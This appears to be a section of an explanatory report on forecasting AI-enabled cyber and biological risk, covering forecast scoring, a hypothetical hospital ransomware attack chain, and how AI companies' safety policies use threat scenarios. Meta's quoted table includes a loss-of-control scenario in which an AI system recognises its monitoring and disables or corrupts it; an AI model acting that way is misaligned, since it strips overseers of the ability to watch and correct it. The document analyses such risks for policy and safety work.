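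Conditions can also make a forecast hard to check. The NCSC saw a "realistic possibility" that critical systems would become more vulnerable to advanced attackers by 2027, assuming "a lag, or no change" in security measures. Martin (2026) reports in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that the UK government has since started using AI to search its own networks for flaws and has committed £60 million to the first phase of a national network of defensive AI agents. A critic could say that the forecast no longer applies because security measures have changed, and the agency could reply that they still lag behind attackers. Settling this would require the assessment to have specified how much improvement would still count as a lag.

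The latest warnings are no easier to score. In November 2026, Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, spoke of a "real prospect" of an unprecedented rise in incidents in the coming months, but "real prospect" isn't a term on the yardstick. One testable version would be that the agency's team supports victims in at least 674 incidents in the year to August 2027, twice as many as the year before. The bands in different assessments are also hard to compare when the claims change. In January 2024, the NCSC thought AI would "almost certainly" increase the volume and impact of attacks. The NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) describes AI as "highly likely" to increase attackers' speed, scale and efficiency. The lower band could reflect less confidence or just a different claim.

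The hospital scenario has one estimate for 2026 and another for 2030. An analyst can score the 2026 estimate, 26%, when that year ends. It would score 0.07 if no hospital closed and 0.55 if one did. The analyst would learn little about AI from either result. Without AI agents, the chance of a closure was about 9%. A year with no closures therefore has a probability of 91% if the agents make no difference and 74% if the analyst's estimate is right. At those rates, it would take 12 years in a row without a closure before the evidence favoured "no difference" by ten to one.

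The analyst can learn much faster by checking the estimate for each step. The estimates imply 20 break-ins during the year, six cases in which a gang reaches the admissions systems, one or two in which it locks them, and 0.3 closures. If investigators find 40 break-ins, the estimate for the number of attempts or the chance of initial access was too low, even if every emergency department stayed open. If the expected number were 20 and attempts were independent, 40 or more break-ins would happen by chance less than once in 1,000 years.

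### A test that AI passed early

For its study *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025), the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters in the winter of 2024–25. They estimated when an AI model would do as well as a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers practical problems in laboratory work with viruses. Most didn't expect this before 2030. OpenAI's o3 model reached that level in April 2025.

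That is a large error, but it counts as roughly one, not 68, because everyone was forecasting the same event. A person whose middle estimate was 2030 may also have given 2025 a real chance. To score the answers properly, the researchers would need each respondent's probability for 2025.

The study's median expert also put the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched the virologists. Taken literally, the higher figure applied as soon as o3 passed the test. But the experts may have been imagining the AI of 2030, which would probably have many other abilities. If so, the condition was met in different circumstances from those they had in mind, and they might reasonably have wanted to revise the 1.5%.

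A year without an epidemic would provide almost no evidence about which figure is better, because the probability of such a year is 99.7% at the lower figure and 98.5% at the higher one. It can therefore take decades to check a forecast of a rare disaster, whereas a forecast of test results can turn out wrong within months.

### The PHP flaws

In October 2026, many people feared an immediate wave of attacks on websites. Security researchers using OpenAI and Google models had found two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that an estimated 70% of websites use. News of the flaws leaked before the fixes were ready. PHP's developers released emergency fixes on 21 October, but attackers with AI might have been able to exploit the flaws before website owners could install the fixes. TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026) reports that the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily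 limited access to their sites.

Five days after the release, attackers had broken into decoy servers that a researcher had left vulnerable. Nobody had reported mass exploitation, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026).

This outcome has at least two possible explanations. The warnings may have exaggerated attackers' ability or willingness to exploit the flaws. Or they may have prompted owners to fix their sites or take them offline in time. If the second explanation is right, an analyst who assumes the first will wrongly lower the estimate for the next such flaw. Data on attempted attacks would help to distinguish the two explanations. Heavy scanning for vulnerable sites with few break-ins would suggest that the defences worked, while little scanning would suggest that attackers weren't very interested.

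The decoys do support one NCSC forecast. In May 2025, the agency wrote that attackers were already exploiting flaws within days of disclosure and that AI would almost certainly shorten this delay. The break-ins show that the delay can still be only days, but a single case can't show whether AI has shortened it.

### Late on capability, early on harm?

These cases suggest that forecasters expect new AI capabilities too late and the resulting harm too early. The virology forecast gave a date that was years too late, and Halstead and Righetti now think their respondents' dates for AI that can write elite exploits are also years too late. The NCSC has also become more worried over time. In 2024 it called advanced uses unlikely in the near term, and by December 2026 it had published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*.

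Harm has been slower to appear. In June 2026, the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the United States, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) warned that AI would transform cyber operations within months. By November, software companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update, and Linux developers had fixed more than 1,000 in a month. But Martin reports that experts had not yet seen a matching rise in attacks exploiting such flaws.

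A simple explanation for the delay is that an attack is a chain of steps. Besides finding a flaw, criminals have to adopt the new tools, get past defences and find a way to profit. Anyone who treats a new capability as if it were an attack will therefore expect harm too soon.

There is stronger evidence that forecasts put AI capabilities too late than that they put harms too early, but it may come from a biased sample, because people remember the tests that AI passed ahead of schedule and forget the predictions that came true on time. The NCSC was apparently right about advanced uses before 2025, and its forecast about fully automated attacks hasn't clearly failed. The agency's growing concern is also weak evidence that its earlier forecasts were too late. Even an agency with unbiased forecasts would revise them upwards twice in a row about a quarter of the time, if each revision were equally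 likely to go up or down. The three assessments also cover different periods, so some of the change comes from looking further ahead.

The case that people predicted harm too early has bigger gaps. Several of the forecasts run to 2027 or 2028, so events can't have proved them too early yet. Victims conceal some attacks, and spies try to conceal all of theirs. Counts of completed harm also omit near misses. Constantin reports that an attack on Poland's energy grid in December 2025 could have cut off power to 500,000 people had it worked. A count of blackouts would leave it out, whether or not the attackers used AI. A correct warning may also lead people to improve their defences and so prevent the harm it described.

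Some findings would count clearly against the pattern. If investigators discovered that AI had caused many serious attacks in 2025 and 2026 that nobody recognised at the time, harm would have come on schedule or even early. The best test of the capability side would be a large set of forecasts recorded in advance, including the dull ones. If AI reached the predicted capabilities late about as often as early, the virology result would look like an unlucky case.

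Even if both errors are real, they can cancel out. Suppose a forecaster expects a capability in 2030 and attacks that use it within a few months. The capability arrives in 2025, but criminals take five years to exploit it, so the attacks begin in 2030. The forecast of harm looks accurate, although both estimates behind it were wrong. If the forecaster then corrects only the error about capability, the next forecast of harm will be about five years too early. In the hospital estimate for 2030, the analyst separated the chance that capable agents exist from the chance that gangs are using them, so the analyst can correct either one against events without changing the other.

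## Using the estimates for decisions and keeping them current

A health ministry might use the hospital scenario to choose which defences to pay for, while the company that makes the AI agents might use it to decide whether to release the next version. Both can work from the same attack chain, but they don't need equally precise estimates.

### How precise the estimate has to be

Finding a weak step requires the least precise estimates. Halving any of the four probabilities halves the expected number of closures, whether that number is 0.30 or 3. The ministry only needs to know which step it can change most easily, and an error in the estimated number of attempts doesn't affect that.

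Ranking defences also requires estimating each one's effect and cost. Suppose better monitoring costs $2 million a year and cuts the chance that an attacker spreads through a network from 0.30 to 0.20. Offline backups cost $4 million a year and cut the chance of a 24-hour disruption from 0.20 to 0.10. Monitoring prevents 0.10 closures a year, at $20 million each, and backups prevent 0.15, at about $27 million each. If backups instead cut the chance of disruption to 0.05, they would cost about $18 million per closure prevented and rank above monitoring. The effects also overlap, so once the ministry has paid for monitoring, backups that cut the chance of disruption to 0.10 prevent only 0.10 closures a year, at $40 million each.

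Deciding whether to pay for either defence is harder, because the ministry then needs the actual number of closures. If every step is a third less likely than the analyst thinks, monitoring costs about $100 million per closure prevented. If every step is 50% more likely, it costs about $4 million.

A capability limit is a level of AI ability at which a developer promises to add safeguards or stop. A developer can set one by working backwards from a tolerable amount of harm. Suppose it decides that AI agents may add at most 0.15 hospital closures a year to the baseline of 0.096, for a total of 0.246. With 200 attempts and the other three steps unchanged, the expected number of closures equals the chance of spreading through a network, so the limit is about 25%. Testers can look for evidence of that ability in a practice network, but they can't test for hospital closures. If AI had also raised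 the number of attempts to 300, the limit would be about 16%, which is below the 20% that gangs manage without AI. The agents would then exceed the tolerance even if they didn't help anyone spread through a network. Limits therefore need a safety margin to allow for errors in the other estimates.

A release decision usually needs the most information: the risk that remains after safeguards, the benefits, and what attackers would do without this particular model. Suppose three companies sell agents that are equally useful to gangs. If one company withdraws its product, the gangs switch to another, so each company can truthfully say that its agents add nothing to the risk. Yet the three products together have raised the chance of a closure from 9% to 26%.

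An estimate is precise enough for a decision if the same choice makes sense at both ends of its range. If the estimated chance of a closure is 10–45%, an emergency drill is justified at either end. But that range is too wide for a ministry that will accept at most a 30% chance, because the limit falls inside it.

### How AI companies use scenarios

Twelve companies have published policies for catastrophic AI risks, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, in its version of April 2026, makes the most direct use of threat scenarios. Meta starts with an outcome it wants to prevent, works out how AI could contribute to it, and lists abilities that would make this possible. Three of its entries, in shortened form, are:

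| Outcome | Threat scenario | Example of an enabling capability |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaper or easier cyberattacks that cause large-scale casualties or significant financial loss | AI helps compromise an organisation with typical security, for much less money or time than without frontier AI | Running a whole intrusion in a hardened corporate network without triggering alarms |
| Automated attacks on unknown flaws in popular software, with the same scale of harm | AI finds and exploits flaws that would take expert teams a month or more to find | Reliably finding and exploiting flaws in complex, real code |
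| People can no longer monitor an AI system while it operates | The system disables or corrupts the monitoring | Recognising that monitoring is in place and interfering with it |

Meta includes an outcome only if it is plausible, catastrophic, either immediate or impossible to remedy, and "net new", meaning that nobody could achieve it at that scale or cost without general-purpose AI. The hospital closure would fail this last condition, which is a baseline test, because gangs could already cause one.

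Meta tests each model before adding safeguards. If deploying the model could "substantially contribute" to any scenario, Meta rates it "high" and will release it only with safeguards that bring the risk down to "moderate". A model is "critical" if continuing to develop it could substantially contribute to a scenario. It is also "critical" if deploying it would enable an otherwise impossible scenario and Meta can't reduce that risk.

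The links between the columns show testers why a test matters. But Meta doesn't define "substantially" or "significant". In the first row, the scenario's victim has typical security but the example capability involves a hardened network, so a model could fail a test of that capability and still be able to break into an ordinary company.

For loss of control, Meta defines outcomes as failures of barriers such as monitoring, rather than as deaths or financial losses. Meta reasons that many routes to disaster pass through the same few failures, while the eventual harm may be impossible to foresee. Defining outcomes this way makes them easier to test for, but it leaves out the part of the scenario between the failure and the harm. Even a good estimate of the likelihood of a monitoring failure therefore wouldn't give the likelihood of a catastrophe.

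Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) begins with capability thresholds. The one for new chemical and biological weapons describes the attacker in fair detail, as a team with, for example, millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes. A model crosses the threshold if it can replace the scarce specialist such a team would otherwise have to recruit. The baseline is a world in which the best AI models are those of 2023. Fixing the year matters because a developer that compared each new model only with the previous one could find little uplift each time while the total kept growing. None of the policy's four thresholds is specifically about cyberattacks.

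The scenarios belong in Anthropic's Risk Reports. For each one, Anthropic has to assess the risk that remains after safeguards and explain whether the benefits justify the overall risk. It also has to acknowledge significant risks even when competitors' models make its own contribution small. If a comparison with competitors plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the report. These requirements address the problem of the three companies whose agents each add nothing to the risk. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* welcomes the added transparency but points out that the reports still rely largely on the company's own account.

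Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is also based on capability levels. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* by Jackson and colleagues reports that the 2025 version sets its cyber threshold at enough uplift to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". Applying that threshold requires a probability, which Google DeepMind doesn't give. OpenAI's policy, in the version that Jackson and colleagues examined, rates a model "high" if it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling up cyber operations. To apply that criterion, OpenAI's staff need an attack chain to identify the bottlenecks.

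### How SaferAI scored the companies

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a paper for SaferAI, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the twelve policies against 65 criteria. The median overall score was 18%. Meta scored highest on risk modelling, with 41%. xAI came second with 31%, partly because it described five steps in designing a biological or chemical weapon. The other companies scored between 4% and 29% on risk modelling.

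No company published a probability or severity for its scenarios, or said what combination of the two it would accept. xAI came close by setting a severity threshold of more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage, but it didn't say what probability of such an event would be too high. Hardly any company described correcting its scenarios with the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model cause harm.

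These scores measure what companies promise in writing. A company with excellent private risk models would score badly if its policy didn't mention them. Stelling and colleagues also didn't judge whether the promised processes were good. The criteria come from earlier work by Campos, one of the assessors, and give higher scores for the kind of quantification that SaferAI recommends. SaferAI also helped write the policy of G42, which came third overall.

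Some of the scores are out of date because they cover Anthropic's policy of May 2025 and Meta's previous framework. The finding about probabilities still seems to hold. Meta's new tables have no column for likelihood, and Anthropic's list of what a Risk Report must contain doesn't include likelihood, although Anthropic (2026) says the reports "quantify risk".

Numbers in a policy make changes easier to notice. xAI's draft policy had specific capability thresholds, which the final version of August 2025 left out. Stelling and colleagues note that Grok 4, which xAI had released in July, exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyber capabilities. Nobody could have made that comparison if the draft had mentioned only "severe" risks.

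### What the EU's code requires

The EU's AI Act requires companies that make the most capable general-purpose models to assess systemic risks, and signing the code of practice is one way to show that they comply. The code's safety and security chapter, published in July 2025, sets three separate tasks for companies that sign. They must develop scenarios for each systemic risk they identify, build their risk modelling on those scenarios, and estimate the probability and severity of the harm.

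The code accepts estimates expressed as qualitative scores, risk matrices or probability distributions. An estimate of "unlikely, high impact" can therefore be enough, although a regulator could hardly use such estimates to compare two companies.

The code also calls for "state of the art" modelling without defining it. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, by Jackson and colleagues, says the field has no consensus on what the term means. A company could therefore argue that a short written scenario qualifies, while SaferAI could argue that only a quantified model does.

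California's law SB 53 may instead encourage large developers to write vague policies, unless regulators ask for specifics. The law requires these developers to publish their policies and allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a developer's own policy. A court could check a promise to keep the success rate of attempts to bypass safeguards below 1% much more easily than a promise of "appropriate" safeguards.

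### Whether to attach a probability at all

Scenario planners in the tradition of Kahn and Wack object to assigning probabilities to scenarios because people then tend to prepare for the most likely one and forget the rest, which planning for several futures is meant to prevent. They have a good case when the response is cheap or useful in many situations. A hospital should rehearse its paper procedures whether the chance of a closure is 10% or 45%, since the rehearsal would also help in a power cut. But a ministry with money for only one of two defences has to compare them, and it can't do that with vivid scenarios alone.

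Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a more fundamental objection in their 2024 essay *AI Existential Risk Probabilities Are Too Unreliable to Inform Policy*. A forecaster can base a probability on how often similar events have happened, on a well-tested theory of how the event comes about, or on personal judgement. They argue that there are no similar events and no such theory for human extinction caused by AI, so forecasters have to rely on judgement, and nobody can measure how good that judgement is for events this rare. They conclude that governments shouldn't treat the resulting numbers as evidence.

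Their argument is persuasive about extinction, but it applies much less to the hospital scenario, because registers show how often phishing works and tests show how well agents move through practice networks. It still applies to any step without such evidence. Multiplying three well-supported probabilities by a guess gives a result no more reliable than the guess.

People who favour numerical estimates mostly defend them as useful rather than accurate. Stelling and colleagues argue that a company that won't say how much risk it accepts still accepts some, and reveals the amount only indirectly, through the safeguards it chooses. Stating the amount lets outsiders challenge it and notice if the company later raises it. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, Jackson and colleagues add that purely descriptive scenarios are hard to compare, which makes it difficult to prioritise safeguards.

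In GovAI's study of computer worms, Halstead and Righetti estimated criminal teams' willingness to attack at 4%, while the median superforecaster estimated it at 90%. If both had written that the teams "might" be willing, nobody would have noticed the disagreement. Readers could tell from the numbers which question to investigate next, though not who was right.

These positions are more compatible than they appear. A number can be too weak to justify a policy, as Narayanan and Kapoor show, and still be useful for finding errors and disagreements, as SaferAI and GovAI show. The danger is that people end up justifying policy with a number meant only for finding errors and disagreements, because a minister may see "26%" without the explanation that came with it.

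*Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) proposes a compromise in which companies use risk estimates to help set capability limits, then rely mainly on those limits for decisions. In the hospital example, the developer would use the expected closures once, to set the 25% limit, and then compare test results with that limit. A bad estimate could still put the limit in the wrong place, but the developer would have chosen the limit before it had a finished model it wanted to sell.

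Test results become harder to interpret as a model approaches a capability limit, which is when deciding whether it has crossed the limit matters most. In February 2026, Anthropic decided that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but said that ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective.

### Keeping an estimate current

In June 2026, the heads of the Five Eyes cyber agencies warned that assumptions about cyber risk "can become outdated in months, not years". NSA's *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026) appeals to business leaders and contains no data, but measurements of AI progress support the warning. At the rate AISI estimated in February, the length of hacking tasks AI can complete grows nearly sixfold between annual reviews but only about 1.6-fold between quarterly ones.

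Other parts of a scenario change more slowly, so the analyst doesn't have to redo everything each quarter. It is more efficient to attach an indicator to each step and decide in advance what result would force a revision. For the hospital, these might be (all invented):

| Step | Indicator | Revise the estimate if |
|---|---|---|
| Initial access | Break-ins at hospital companies | There are 10 or more in a quarter, instead of the expected five |
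| Spread inside the network | Success of downloadable models in a named test intrusion | Any model succeeds in at least half of its runs |
| Deployment without being stopped | Time from first login to locked systems in investigated attacks | The median falls below the time staff need to isolate machines |
| Disruption lasting 24 hours | Emergency departments that pass an unannounced drill with paper procedures | The share changes by 10 percentage points |

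A lower trigger for break-ins raises more false alarms but detects a real increase sooner. If the true average is five a quarter and break-ins are independent, 10 or more will occur by chance in about 3% of quarters, so a trigger of 10 has about a 12% chance of causing at least one false alarm a year. Raising the trigger to 12 cuts that yearly chance to about 2%. But if the true average doubled to ten a quarter, break-ins would reach the lower trigger in the first quarter 54% of the time and the higher one only 30%. The lower trigger is the better choice because a revision takes only a few days of work, while a missed doubling could leave hospitals unprepared.

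The last indicator follows from another point in the NSA statement, that leaders need to be confident their defences will work in a real incident. A survey of how many hospitals own offline backups wouldn't show how many have ever tried to restore their systems from them.

Some events should lead to a revision whatever the indicators show, such as the police breaking up the largest gang, the ministry requiring offline backups, or investigators finding the first attack in which an agent carried out every step. A change in how the incident register defines a closure should also lead to a revision, because the estimate would then refer to a different event.

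AI companies use similar triggers. Meta reviews its framework at least once a year and promises to update a model's report promptly after a major incident, or if it releases the weights of a previously closed model. Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. It also promises a separate analysis within 30 days of finding that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks of serious misalignment or automated research than those it has already analysed publicly.

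Most of these triggers depend on changes to the company's own model. But an old model can become more dangerous without changing, for example when someone publishes better tools for running it as an agent. Stelling and colleagues scored ten of the twelve companies at 10% or less for tracking such outside changes.

The wording, as well as the numbers, may need revising. Anthropic's policy of February 2026 had a threshold for AI that doubles the pace of AI progress. Readers pointed out that this could mean either twice as much progress or twice as much work from each researcher, and Anthropic clarified in April that it meant twice as much progress. In May, it rewrote the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons to match the threat more closely.

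Anthropic publishes a dated list of such changes with brief reasons, and anyone who maintains a threat scenario should do the same. Otherwise an outsider can't tell whether a company moved a limit because of new evidence or because its latest model was about to cross it. The analyst should also keep every old estimate, since an overwritten forecast can't be scored.

### Questions to ask of a finished assessment

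A reader who has to act on someone else's assessment can check it with these questions:

1. After the date has passed, could people who disagree about AI still agree on whether the event happened?
2. Does the likelihood cover a single year or the whole period up to it?
3. What does the estimate assume about AI's abilities, attackers' access to them and the state of defences?
4. Who are the attackers, how many are there, and what counts as one attempt?
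5. How likely is the same harm without AI, and does that baseline include competitors' models?
6. Which routes to the harm did the analyst leave out, and how much did they add to allow for them?
7. Did the experts estimate each step on the assumption that the attacker had already passed the earlier ones?
8. Which numbers come from records or tests, which are guesses, and which affect the result most?
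9. Did anyone estimate the total separately, before seeing the steps?
10. Would the decision be the same at both ends of the range?
11. What would make the analyst change the estimate, who is watching for it, and when is the next review?
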